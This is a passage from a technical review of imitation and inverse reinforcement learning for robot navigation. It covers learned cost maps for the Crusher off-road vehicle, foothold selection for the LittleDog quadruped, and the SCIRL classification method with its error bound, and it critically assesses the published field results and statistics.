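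Both offline tests also give learning an advantage, because they score a map by how well its routes match drawn routes, which is what the learner was trained to do. The engineers were trying to make a map that was good to drive on. If people draw bad routes, for example because they can't see a ditch under trees from above, a learned map could match the drawings closely and still send the vehicle into hazards.

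### Driving on the learned maps

The field tests were held across the continental United States, on courses of up to 20 km. In 2005 and 2006, Crusher's team mainly used engineered overhead maps, with smaller tests of an early version of maximum margin planning in 2006. LEARCH became the default in 2007 and 2008. The reported test distances grew over time. The abstract of Silver and colleagues' 2008 paper gives 150 km in the conference proceedings and 300 km in the university's own record. By 2009, Ratliff and colleagues were reporting more than 600 km of driving monitored by the programme's sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres of other tests.

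These distances show that the maps were dependable enough for routine use, but not how much the maps contributed, since onboard sensors can steer the vehicle around many of a map's mistakes. The National Robotics Engineering Center's *Off-Road Autonomy* page gives an average of 12 km between requests for human help, but that figure also describes the whole navigation system rather than the maps alone.

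Two direct comparisons come closer to measuring the maps' effect. The team drove Crusher over the same course with a learned map and with an engineered one, changing nothing else, and repeated the comparison at a different site several months later. On the second course, they also drove without an overhead map. They scored each run by the total cost of the ground the vehicle crossed, as computed by its onboard perception system at close range.

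| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2% farther on the first course and 3% farther on the second, but the total cost was 23% and 15% lower. It also drove faster, and if average speed means distance divided by time, it finished the first course nearly three minutes sooner and the second in about the same time. The learned map seems to have led the vehicle along slightly longer routes over easier ground.

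On the second course, the engineered map reduced the total cost by 21% compared with driving without a map, and the learned map reduced it by 33%. Having any overhead map therefore mattered more than how the team had set its costs. However, the highest cost on the run with the engineered map was more than twice the highest cost without a map, so at some point the vehicle crossed ground that looked worse to its sensors than any it met without a map. This could be bad luck, since a maximum depends on a single place, but the learned map had a lower maximum than the engineered map on both courses.

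Silver and colleagues treated every stretch between two waypoints as an independent trial. Under that assumption, the improvements in average cost and speed were statistically significant at the 5% and 10% levels, respectively. With waypoints typically 200 to 1,000 m apart, a 6 km course has only about 6 to 30 such stretches. Stretches from the same run are also not fully independent, because they share the same weather, map and any peculiarities of that day. The test effectively consisted of two courses, with one run per map on each, which is too little evidence to say how large the advantage would be at a third site.

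The score is open to question because it comes from a cost function that engineers had tuned by hand. Silver and colleagues defend it by arguing that this function had produced safe driving in many earlier tests and used far more detailed data than any overhead map. The score is at least independent of the drawn routes, so the field comparison doesn't share the offline tests' bias towards learning. It would probably favour the engineered map if the engineers who tuned the sensors' costs had the same preferences as those who made that map, but the engineered map still did worse.

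But the onboard costs also helped steer the vehicle on every run, since the planner added them to the overhead costs, so the relative scale of the two matters. If a learned map assigns twice as high a cost as the sensors do to the same kind of ground, the planner will take a long detour within sensor range to save a short stretch beyond it. Silver and colleagues note that one unit of cost doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in the learned map as it does in the sensor costs. Part of the difference between the maps could therefore come from how well each map's scale happened to match that of the sensors, rather than from how well it ranked the terrain.

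## Crusher's onboard sensors: costs learned from human driving

The cost map from Crusher's own sensors changed continually during a drive, whereas an overhead map stays the same. Six laser scanners and four sets of cameras described the ground up to 20 m away. As the vehicle approached a bush, the bush's measured height and density changed, and the planner had to find a new route. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2011) extended LEARCH to this setting, using drives instead of drawn routes as demonstrations. *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Schmittle, 2025) still lists hidden ground and limited sensor range among the main obstacles to working out where a robot can drive.

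### Replaying a drive

The extended algorithm turns one drive into many planning problems, each limited to what the sensors had detected by a certain moment:

1. An operator drives the vehicle by remote control through a series of waypoints while a computer records the path and the raw sensor data.
2. Afterwards, the perception software processes the recording up to a moment t and computes a feature vector for every cell visible at that moment.
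3. The rest of the drive, from the vehicle's position at t to the goal, becomes the demonstration for that moment.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 at regular intervals along the drive.
5. It then runs LEARCH on all the moments together, treating each as a separate map, but subtracts the loss field from visible cells only and labels only those cells.

The cost of a route at moment t has two parts:

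Σ c(f_t(x)) over visible cells + Σ c̄(x) over unseen cells.

Here f_t(x) is the feature vector of cell x as perceived at time t, c is the function being learned, and c̄ is the robot's existing rule for unseen ground, such as an overhead cost map or a constant. The corrections apply only to visible cells because training can't change c̄. The robot uses the same c at every moment, so c has to work for a bush at 18 m as well as at 3 m.

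The rule for unseen ground still affects the learned costs. Suppose the direct route crosses 5 visible cells of brush and 40 unseen cells, the detour crosses 9 visible cells of grass and 43 unseen cells, and the operator takes the detour. If grass and unseen ground both cost 1 per cell, brush must cost more than 2.4 per cell for the detour to have the lower total cost. If unseen ground costs 4 instead, brush must cost more than 4.2. The learned costs are therefore fitted to the c̄ used in training, and a team that replaces its overhead map may have to train again.

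Engineers can retrain the system without new driving because the recordings contain raw sensor data. When they add or change a feature, they can run the old recordings through the new perception software and learn a new cost function.

### Moments when the drive was not the plan

Ideally, the demonstration at moment t would be the route the operator intended at that moment, but the recording contains only what the operator did next, which can be quite different. For example, an operator might head for a gap between two banks, discover a dead end, back out and drive around. Before the dead end comes into view, the operator probably plans to drive straight through, but the demonstration recorded for that moment goes into the gap, back out and around. No sensible cost function would make this the lowest-cost route. Turning back makes sense a moment later, once the end wall is visible.

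Silver and colleagues remove such moments automatically. For each drive, they first train a cost function on that drive alone, using more complex regressors than those in the final function. They then compute the hinge loss at every moment and discard the statistical outliers. If even an overly flexible function can't fit a moment that conflicts with the rest of the drive, the demonstration is probably flawed there.

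Unseen ground could distort this test. For example, a detour 300 m ahead might add 100 to the demonstration's cost, even though the visible part of the drive matches the planned route exactly. The program therefore replans the demonstration before computing the loss. It keeps the visible part within a corridor around the driven line and lets the planner choose the rest under c̄, which removes the extra 100 in this example.

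A moment of driving can also look inconsistent because the robot's features are inadequate. If the operator avoids a bog that the sensors can't distinguish from a meadow, the filter may discard the only evidence that a feature is missing. Silver and colleagues accept this loss because the learner couldn't have used the example anyway. They suggest that an engineer examine the discarded moments.

In a test on only one drive, the filter removed about 10% of the moments. The training loss on the remaining moments fell from 0.532 to 0.493, and the loss on separate validation drives fell from 0.596 to 0.582. The validation improvement is only about 2%, but it matters more, because removing moments that conflict with the rest of the training drive would be expected to lower the training loss anyway.

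Normalised gradients and corridors, which had helped with drawn routes, also lowered the validation loss here. Corridors had only a small effect, with the loss staying between 0.588 and 0.604 for all widths up to about 1.8 m. These were controlled comparisons on the same recordings, but they measured how closely planned routes matched the operator's path, not how safely the vehicle drove. The conference paper bases its loss on the number of cells two paths share, so a value near 0.6 suggests that more than half of each planned route lay off the driven line, though perhaps only by a cell or two.

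### Costs for a planner that cannot turn sharply

Crusher had two planners. Field D* found a long-range route without considering how tightly the vehicle could turn. A local planner compared a limited set of short manoeuvres that the vehicle could make. It added the cost of each manoeuvre to the cost of the Field D* route from the manoeuvre's end to the goal. The vehicle began the manoeuvre with the lowest total, and the planner chose again before the vehicle had completed it.

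The choice of planner during training affects the learned costs. Suppose that grass costs 1 per cell and that a straight route crosses 8 cells of grass and 2 of bush. Field D* can go around the bush by crossing 11 cells of grass, so it does this if bush costs more than 1.5 per cell. The local planner's tightest swerve crosses 16 cells of grass, so it goes around only if bush costs more than 4. Training with Field D* might give bush a cost of 2. The straight route would then cost 12, more than Field D*'s detour at 11 but less than the swerve at 16, so the local planner would drive through the bush.

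Training must therefore use the local planner and compare the human's drive with the single plan that the planner returns at each moment. Joining the manoeuvres from many planning cycles would give a more realistic path but the wrong corrections. To start a swerve, the planner must prefer a large turn at that moment, even if later replanning shortens the turn.

The local planner also has so few manoeuvres that it may be unable to match what the operator did, and the mismatch adds noise to the corrections. In *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) therefore replaced each driven path with a similar one that the local planner could produce. They first learned costs for Field D*, then used them to score every available manoeuvre by its average cost per unit of distance.

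With bush at 2, the straight route has an average cost of 1.2 and the swerve 1, so the swerve becomes the new demonstration. Ranking routes by total cost would have picked the straight route, because costs learned for Field D* are usually too low for a planner with limited turning. But average cost alone would favour wandering indefinitely over easy ground, so the score also penalises length, and the program tunes this penalty on validation drives.

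### Learned and engineered costs on the same vehicle

Engineers had already spent more than three years adjusting Crusher's onboard cost function. According to Silver and colleagues, version-control records show 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, and they estimate that this work took hundreds of hours. The learned function was trained on less than an hour of driving that covered less than 3 km. Three operators recorded the driving over several months, in different places and weather, and this took a few hours of people's time.

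This comparison of effort is not controlled. The engineers were also adapting the function to new sites and new features, while the learner started with perception software that had been improving over the same years. The figure for learning also leaves out the work of developing the algorithm. But even if the engineers spent only a tenth of their time choosing costs, that would still be tens of hours, compared with a few hours for learning.

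Silver and colleagues argue that three kilometres of recorded driving was enough because it supplied hundreds of thousands of examples of cells to cross and millions of cells to avoid. These examples are far from independent, since replaying the drive presents the same ground repeatedly from slightly different distances. A drive this short can also cover only a limited range of terrain. Silver and colleagues say a few more minutes of driving are enough to adapt the cost function to a new site.

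The field comparison was more controlled. Crusher drove 295 legs between waypoints with each of four cost functions, a total of about 150 km, and Silver and colleagues compared each learned function with the engineered one leg by leg. They recorded the vehicle's motion and the number of emergency stops for safety. They couldn't score the runs by the cost of the ground crossed, as they had for the overhead maps, because the onboard cost function was what they were testing. The stop counts in the table come from their published rates per leg.

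| Onboard cost function | Distance per leg (m) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Turning rate (°/s) | Motor current (A) | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 130.7 | 3.24 | 6.56 | 7.53 | 8 |
| Learned with Field D* | 123.8 | 3.34 | 4.96 | 7.11 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 127.3 | 3.28 | 5.93 | 7.35 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, after replacing driven paths | 124.3 | 3.39 | 5.08 | 7.02 | 9 |

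The function learned with Field D* had 16 safety stops, twice as many as the engineered one's 8, as expected from the bush example. Silver and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, although a simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The vehicle drove better with the last function in the table than with the engineered one, turning 23% less, drawing 7% less motor current and travelling 5% less distance per leg. Silver and colleagues suggest that the engineered function had assigned high costs to harmless ground, which made the vehicle swerve unnecessarily. The reduction in turning is the most certain of these results. The increase in speed is less certain, because the journal article marks it as significant but the conference paper gives a p-value of 0.15 for the same averages.

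Smoother driving doesn't show that the costs were better. Crusher also drove faster and turned less with the function learned using Field D*, partly because it failed to avoid things it should have avoided. The safety stops are needed to distinguish better costs from this kind of failure, and there were very few of them. The conference paper reports 10 stops rather than 9 for what appears to be the same learned function. With either count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to three times that of the engineered function, so the claim of equal safety means only that the test found no difference.

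Crusher also drove hundreds of kilometres using learned costs for both the overhead maps and the onboard sensors, but these drives included no comparison. The onboard result is more modest than the overhead-map result because learning only roughly matched the engineered function, though it took far less of the experts' time.

### Learning how to drive as well as where

All these functions assigned costs only to terrain, but drivers also have preferences about motion. Suppose an operator crosses uniform grass in a gentle curve of 12 cells, although a route with two sharp turns would take only 10. With terrain costs alone, this drive is an unachievable example. If each sharp turn also costs k and grass costs g per cell, the curve has a lower total cost whenever 12g < 10g + 2k, or k > g, so a drive that looked like noise now provides evidence about the cost of turning.

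The mathematics of maximum margin planning already allows this, because its feature vectors can describe a state and an action together. The 2010 journal article left such costs to future work and suggested that poorly modelled motion preferences were one reason the planner couldn't reproduce human driving. Silver's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (2010), then treated terrain costs and driving styles as two parts of one learning problem.

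Learning both together makes the demonstrations more ambiguous. A driver who passes close to a bush may not mind bushes much, or may dislike turning. Separating these explanations requires training drives in which the two preferences conflict in different ways, such as sharp turns on open ground and gentle ones near obstacles.

*Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) directly compares learned manoeuvre preferences with hand-tuned parameters, both in simulation and on a real vehicle. It reports that learning produced better driving with less work for the expert. This comparison is stronger evidence than the tuning history of Crusher's onboard costs, but its outcome still depends on the skill and patience of whoever did the hand tuning.

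### Requesting useful demonstrations

An hour of driving can be very repetitive. On Crusher, people decided where to record, so they had to guess which terrain the learner still handled badly. In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) had the system request particular demonstrations instead. One method looks for situations that are novel to the system, and the other looks for situations in which it is uncertain.

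For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 50) produce the same route at the first of the two thickets from the beginning, but different routes at the second. A demonstration at the second thicket would rule out one of these pairs of weights, while another at the first might add no information.

Checking for disagreement between cost functions can miss terrain that is entirely new. If the training drives included no ice, every function that fits them might wrongly give a frozen pond a low cost because it is as flat and smooth as a road, and the check would find no disagreement. A novelty test could flag the pond because its features differ from those in the training set, but it would also flag harmless terrain, such as a field of unfamiliar flowers.

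Silver and colleagues found that their methods improved generalisation and reduced the expert's work. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) addresses a related problem with a reinforcement learning system that asks for a demonstration after estimating its uncertainty about a complete attempt at a task. In a pilot study with 18 people, the system learned faster than the methods it was compared with, took significantly less of the participants' time, and felt less demanding to them.

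## LittleDog: footstep and body-path costs for a walking robot

An operator could teach Crusher by driving it. A walking robot is harder to teach by demonstration because the operator has to choose a place for every foot at every step, and even experts struggle to do that well across a whole field of rocks. Researchers therefore taught LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, with smaller demonstrations, down to a single footstep.

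Boston Dynamics built LittleDog, and DARPA used it for a research programme called Learning Locomotion. Byl, Shkolnik and colleagues, who took part, describe the goal as a controller that could walk the robot across rough ground. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues report in *Fast, Robust Quadruped Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that six teams had identical robots and test equipment. The robot is about 30 cm long and weighs 2.5 kg, with three motors in each leg and a usable leg length of about 13 cm. It walked over interchangeable boards, 61 cm square, with steps, logs, slopes or rocks. A laser scanner had measured every board to the nearest millimetre beforehand, and a motion capture system tracked the robot's position, so the teams could leave aside most of the perception problems that Crusher had faced.

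Planning all the joints at once isn't practical. The 12 joint angles and the body's position and orientation make 18 variables, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10¹⁸ states. The systems described here instead plan in stages. One planner may find a rough path for the body, another picks footholds, and a controller then computes the joint movements that put each foot in place. The controller mostly deals with geometry and balance, but the planners need a cost function to weigh rough ground against a long reach, or a firm foothold against progress towards the goal.

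### Choosing a single foothold

In *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa taught LittleDog to choose one step at a time. An operator walked the robot across a rocky board by remote control, and each step gave one training example, consisting of the stance, the foot that moved next and the place where it landed. For each example, the learner considered a 31 by 31 grid of possible landing places. It treated each of these 961 places as a class and aimed to give the operator's choice the lowest cost.

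This is maximum margin planning with plans that are one step long. If fᵢ(y) is the feature vector of landing place y in example i, and yᵢ is the operator's choice, the hinge loss is

c(fᵢ(yᵢ)) − min {c(fᵢ(y)) − Lᵢ(y)},

where the minimum is over the 961 places and Lᵢ(y) is the loss for stepping on y. With so few candidates, the program can compute every cost and doesn't need a search algorithm. The loss also no longer has to be a sum over cells.

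The cost function is a sum of small neural networks, built by boosting. In each round, every example supplies one +1 label and one −1 label, which rules out the bias that overlong routes caused on Crusher's maps.

Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Learning to Search* with better features and neural networks with 15 hidden units. Some features describe the step itself, such as the distances from the landing place to the three standing feet and to the moving foot's old position. Another measures stability as e^{−r}, where r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the supporting feet after the step. A thin triangle, over which the robot can easily lose its balance, gives a value close to 1. The remaining features describe the ground by its average height at several scales and by the parameters of curved surfaces fitted to it at two scales.

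The two experiments also used different losses. If d is the distance from a landing place to the operator's choice, the first loss was 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), which levels off at 1, and the second was d²/2σ², which keeps growing. Suppose σ is 5 cells and the operator's choice is at the centre of the square. The two losses are then:

| Distance from the operator's choice | Loss that levels off | Squared-distance loss |
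|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 cells | 0.86 | 2 |
| 21.2 cells (a corner) | 1.00 | 9 |

Both losses require almost no margin over the neighbouring cells, which is sensible because those cells have nearly the same features. The squared distance requires a much larger margin at the corner than 10 cells away. Ratliff and colleagues report that ordinary boosting, which adds corrections directly to the cost, generalised well only when the loss stayed between 0 and 1. LEARCH multiplies costs instead, which gave them enough range to use the squared distance. Exponentiating doesn't change which of the 961 places has the lowest cost, so for single steps it helps only through its effect on training.

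The evidence that this worked is mostly qualitative. Pictures from a validation set show the predicted and demonstrated steps over a map of the learned costs. The operator often placed the robot's feet in cracks, where they held more firmly, and the learned function gave cracks a low cost. On flat ground, the predicted steps stayed within the legs' reach. But Ratliff and colleagues don't give an average error or the number of training steps. They also show a predicted sequence of steps over rocks, but it is on the same terrain as the demonstrations, so it is a weak test of how the function would do on new ground.

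Choosing each step separately is similar to the action copying that produced poor routes in the 2006 map tests. It is more likely to work for footsteps, because a slope or an overlong reach causes trouble immediately. But the predictor learns only the operator's tendency to step forwards and isn't given a goal, so it can't steer the robot around a pile of rocks. Ratliff and colleagues considered one-step choices sufficient for the boards they used.

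The 2007 paper also applies the method to a three-fingered robot hand, using 23 example grasps that a person chose in simulation. The program divided the possible grasps into 2,496 cells, covering 48 rotations of the hand, 13 finger spreads and 4 distances from the object. In each test, it trained on 22 examples and predicted the grasp for the remaining one. The predictions were usually sensible, although the paper notes that some were unstable. One predicted grasp held a shark by its fins, which people avoid because fins bend, but the features described only shape.

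### Combining advice about paths and footsteps

In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng learned costs for a whole crossing without asking anyone to demonstrate one. The expert gave two simpler kinds of advice. The expert showed a path for the robot's body across the board, without footholds, and also found places where the robot had stepped badly and marked where the foot should have gone.

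To learn from both kinds of advice at once, the method links the costs of the two planners. One position h of the body is compatible with many placements s of the feet. Its cost is the average of theirs:

C(h) = (1/N(h)) Σ wᵀf(s),

where N(h) is the number of placements. This average is linear in w, so a body path and a footstep correction both constrain the same weights. In terms of costs, the constraints are:

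- For correction j, wᵀf(s) ≤ wᵀf(s′) − 1 + ξⱼ, where s is the expert's placement and s′ is any other placement the robot could have reached in one step.
- For body path i, wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ wᵀFᵢμ − 1 + ηᵢ, where the columns of Fᵢ are the averaged features and μ is any path for the body.

The learner minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty on the slack variables ξⱼ and ηᵢ. It starts with only the footstep constraints, solves for w, and plans the best body path under those weights. If that path violates its constraint, the learner adds the constraint and solves again.

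An invented example shows why the two kinds of advice complement each other. Let a smooth foothold cost b and a rough one b + k. The expert moves a step from rough to smooth ground, which requires b ≤ b + k − 1, or k ≥ 1. The base cost b cancels out, so the shortest weight vector sets it to zero. Smooth ground then costs nothing, and the robot will walk any distance over it to avoid a single rough foothold. Now suppose the expert also draws a body path over 10 rough cells instead of a detour over 20 smooth ones. This adds the condition 10(b + k) ≤ 20b, or b ≥ k. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both conditions has b = 1 and k = 1, so each smooth cell in a detour now adds to the path's cost.

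With these weights, the direct path and the detour both cost 20 because the path constraint has no effective margin. The paths μ include the expert's own path, which can't cost 1 less than itself, so ηᵢ is always at least 1 and cancels the margin over every other path. Kolter and colleagues acknowledge that with path advice alone, the formula would return zero weights. When they trained on paths alone, they therefore scaled the margin with a loss, as maximum margin planning does. They considered the problem less serious when footstep corrections were also available. Those corrections do have a margin, but it is the same for every alternative, so the expert's foothold has to cost less by the same amount whether the alternative is right beside it or far away.

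On LittleDog, the features included the slope and roughness of the ground around each foot at several scales, the foot's distance from its desired position, and the size of the support triangle. The body-path planner averaged these features over the ground within 3 cm of each foot's usual position. The footstep planner then followed the body path, planning five steps ahead.

The training data consisted of one body path and 20 footstep corrections on a fairly easy board, and took about 10 minutes to collect. Kolter and colleagues then tested the robot on that board and on a much harder one that it had not trained on:

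| Advice used in training | Easy board (s) | Hard board (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 | 45.7 |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 | fell |

The robot fell on the hard board without the footstep corrections and crossed it with them. Adding the body path to the training saved 2 seconds on the easy board and 10 on the hard one, where the robot trained on footsteps alone took a very roundabout route. Such a route would be expected if comparing single steps doesn't determine how heavily to penalize a detour.

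Path advice alone did worse than no training on the easy board. One likely reason is that a body path contains little information about stance. When the planner averages features around each foot's usual position, its measures of reach and balance should be much the same everywhere, so the path can't show how much they matter. However, Kolter and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a single fall may be bad luck.

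For a more systematic comparison, Kolter and colleagues simulated grids of 100 rooms with random costs and compared their method with learning from complete, cell-by-cell demonstrations. Their method produced better routes with few training examples, but complete demonstrations did better with many, partly because a planner that first chooses rooms and then a path through each can miss the best overall route.

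Before this work, the same researchers had spent several weeks tuning a footstep controller by hand. None of their attempts significantly outperformed the controller trained on 10 minutes of advice, and many did much worse. Like the evidence from Crusher's engineers, this was not designed as a fair comparison. The learned controller was still fast for its time. Kolter and colleagues note that the fastest run by any team in the programme's public evaluations took 39 seconds, on terrain of comparable length and difficulty.

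### Terrain templates

Kolter and colleagues still had to choose the terrain features by hand. Slope and roughness may not distinguish a hollow that holds a foot securely from one that traps it. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues (2009) instead learned the features as terrain templates, which are height maps of the ground around a foothold. Small templates capture whether a foot is likely to slip. Larger ones capture nearby drops and obstacles that the leg might hit.

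Stein (2013), in *Learning Robot Locomotion*, describes the training in detail:

1. An expert looks through records of the robot's runs and marks better footholds than the ones it chose.
2. For each marked foothold, the program cuts out height maps at several scales and adds them to a library.
3. Each template in the library becomes a feature, whose value at a new foothold measures how similar the ground there is to the template.
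4. A classifier learns the weights from the expert's choices, and the program discards every template whose weight is zero.

For the classifier, let z be the feature vector of a rejected foothold minus that of the expert's choice. The expert's choice costs less when wᵀz is positive. Training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵀz)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where the first sum is over all pairs of a chosen and a rejected foothold. The penalty on the absolute values of the weights, unlike one on their squares, sets many of them to exactly zero. This keeps the library small enough to use while the robot is walking.

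The first term is a logistic loss, which treats the expert's choice as probabilistic. It keeps falling as wᵀz grows, whereas a hinge loss is zero once the margin is met. It also includes a separate term for each rejected foothold. A foothold right beside the expert's choice has almost the same features, so its term stays near log 2, or 0.69, whatever the weights, but the other footholds still count. The structured hinge loss counts only the worst violation, so under the Hamming field the second lane of a road could hide the other violations.

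The system learned from about 100 expert footholds, and Stein reports 21 test runs on a board it had not seen. Templates alone did much better than standard features such as slope and curvature, and combining the two did best. With the combined features, the robot reached the goal every time, and its feet slipped an average of 17.3 mm per step, compared with 13.4 mm on flat ground. Even if all 21 runs used the combined features, a robot with a 13% chance of falling on each run would still complete them all about one time in twenty. The ranking of the feature sets is more informative than the perfect score because it compares them on the same robot and shows what the templates added.

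To plan a path for the body, Kalakrishnan and colleagues put the robot's centre in each 1 cm cell of the board in turn, with its feet in their usual stance. They added up the scores of the five best footholds within reach of each foot. Dijkstra's algorithm then found the best route to the goal from every cell.

Scoring a position by its five best footholds can lead to a very different path from scoring it by the average of all its footholds, as Kolter and colleagues did. Suppose there are 50 possible footholds around one foot. At one position, all of them cost 5. At another, 45 cost 9 and the other 5 cost 1. The first position has the lower average, 5 against 8.2, but the five best footholds at the second cost only 1 each. The robot chooses where to step, so it can use the good footholds and ignore the rest if it places its feet accurately. If its feet often land slightly off target, the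 average is a better guide. Kolter and colleagues suggest this may be why averaging worked well on their robot.

The average also keeps the body-path cost linear in w. A cost based on the five best footholds isn't linear, because which five are best depends on the weights, and path advice would then make the training problem harder to solve. Kalakrishnan and colleagues avoided this by learning from foothold choices alone. As in the example of smooth and rough ground, these choices can't determine how long a detour is worth making, so that has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

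The complete system crossed every type of terrain in their laboratory at 7.2 to 13 cm per second, or about a quarter to two fifths of a body length per second. The hardest rocks were 10 cm high, about three quarters of the robot's usable leg length. For most terrain, the planner chose the next four footholds one at a time, always taking the best available. On wide gaps this could leave the robot in a stance with no good next step, so the planner instead searched for a complete sequence of footsteps before the robot set off. This allowed the robot to cross gaps of up to 15 cm. A person still had to choose the strategy for each type of terrain. An independent team also tested the software on boards that its developers had never seen, and in the final tests the robot crossed all of them.

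### How much of the success came from the costs

Whole-system results like these don't isolate the effect of learned costs, because the robots also had very capable controllers. These gave the robots abilities that better foothold costs would not have produced. Kalakrishnan and colleagues used force sensors in the feet to adjust each leg's push against the ground, which let LittleDog walk over wooden planks up to 4 cm high that were missing from its map. Another program shaped the body's motion so the robot could pass smoothly from one set of supporting feet to the next.

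Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, learned costs for LittleDog with what they call a simple inverse optimal control technique, meaning one that learns a cost function from behaviour. They similarly credit learning with substantially reducing the work of designing cost functions, and attribute the robot's robustness to replanning its full trajectory in real time, along with reflexes and feedback control. Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, likewise present learning and rapid recovery as the two central themes of their system. The best evidence about the costs themselves therefore comes from comparing different kinds of advice and comparing templates with standard features, since each comparison changed the training and kept the same kind of robot.

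LittleDog also benefited from being tested in a laboratory, where motion capture largely removed errors in its estimated position. Such errors can make a robot place its foot several centimetres from the intended spot, so that even a good foothold cost is of little use. Stein compares LittleDog with Messor, a six-legged robot that estimated its own position and learned which footholds slip by trying them in simulation, without an expert. On difficult terrain, Messor succeeded in 10% of runs when it had to walk in a straight line, and in 6 of 10 when an operator supplied a suitable path. Position errors caused most of the failures in the first case and all of them in the second.

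### Foothold selection in 2025 and 2026

Many newer quadrupeds have no separate planner to choose footsteps and assign a cost to each foothold. Instead, their engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, usually in simulation, to turn sensor readings and a desired direction of travel into joint movements. Some systems use two networks, with a slower one sending commands to a faster one that controls the legs.

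This removes the need for an expert to correct footsteps, but engineers commonly write the reward for training by hand. They have to decide how much to penalise a slip or wasted energy relative to slow progress, a kind of trade-off that Kolter and colleagues found hard to tune. However, a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, so engineers can see the effects of a poor reward and change it.

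Learned controllers have not fully replaced footstep planning, which remains useful where only a few places are safe to step on. Researchers still develop planners for such terrain. A current planner may divide the robot's camera view into flat patches, treat these as candidate footholds, and compute leg movements that reach them. The geometry of the ground then provides much of the guidance that the LittleDog teams got from expert advice.

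Learning is also still used to choose footholds. LittleDog's feet were small balls, so the ground around a single point described a foothold fairly well. Robots now have feet of many shapes, but planners often still model every foot as a ball or a flat plate, as Tolomei, Belter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-based Foot-Shape-Aware Foothold Selection for Quadrupedal Robots*. Their method learns to select footholds that suit the shape of the robot's feet.

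## Reward learning by classification and by inverse optimisation

The LittleDog learner that chose one foothold at a time needed no search algorithm in training, but its features described only the next step, so it couldn't steer the robot around a pile of rocks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues kept the one-step choice but described each action by the features the expert would encounter after taking it. They called this method structured classification for IRL (SCIRL).

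### Classifying actions by what follows them

Let m(s, a) be the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and then behaves as the expert would. A feature met t steps later counts γᵗ times, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If a state's cost is linear in its features, wᵀm(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking a and then following the expert. Klein and colleagues write all this in rewards, so the signs here are reversed. Training has three steps:

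1. Estimate m(s, a) for every demonstrated state and every action available there.
2. Treat each state as an input, the expert's action as its correct class, and wᵀm(s, a) as the score, with the lowest score winning.
3. Train a margin classifier and return its weights w as the weights of the cost function.

Klein and colleagues train the classifier by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ (wᵀm(sᵢ, aᵢ) − min {wᵀm(sᵢ, a) − L(sᵢ, a)}) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

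where L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. This is the structured hinge loss again, except that the minimum is over a handful of actions instead of every possible plan.

Suppose the expert turns left at a fork, crosses 1 cell of grass and then follows 10 cells of road to the goal. The right turn starts on road, but a ravine ahead makes that route 41 road cells long. A classifier that sees only the next cell learns that grass is better than road. If the classifier instead compares undiscounted totals for the two routes, with a cost of r per road cell and g per grass cell, the left turn wins by a margin of at least 1 when 10r + g ≤ 41r − 1, so g can be as high as 31r − 1. The ravine affects this comparison through the length of the right-hand route, even though no feature encodes it.

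Estimating m requires evaluating one fixed policy, which is much easier than repeatedly finding the best policy. Maximum margin planning needs that repeated planning, but its planner also finds the competing routes. SCIRL, however, needs information about how the expert would continue after a wrong turn, which a demonstration doesn't show.

### What the error bound assumes

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is close to optimal under the learned costs. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the expert's discounted cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most

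(C/(1 − γ)) (ε_m + 2γ ε_c c_max/(1 − γ)).

Here ε_c is the fraction of the expert's states in which the classifier picks a different action, and c_max is the largest absolute cost of any state. The term ε_m measures error in the estimated totals, and is the largest error in wᵀm(s, a) over the actions minus the smallest, averaged over states. C, which is always at least 1, compares where the robot could go with where the expert goes. It is a discounted average over the number of steps taken. The quantity averaged is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, of the chance of being in a state after that many steps to the expert's chance of being there.

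If γ = 0.9, costs lie between −1 and 1, and the totals are exact, a classifier that errs in 1% of states gives a bound of 1.8C. At a 10% error rate the bound is 18C, which is almost uninformative because the total discounted costs of any two policies differ by at most 20.

C is the bigger problem for route planning. If the robot can reach a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite because the ratio's denominator is zero. For example, a driver who stays on the road never visits the grass beside it, although one turn of the wheel would get there. The theorem is therefore useful when randomness, such as random traffic, takes the expert through most of the states, but it guarantees nothing when the demonstrations are a few routes drawn on a map.

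The bound also holds for zero costs. Klein and colleagues reply that training is very unlikely to return a classifier with zero weights, because it would choose actions at random and, with five actions, have an error of 80%.

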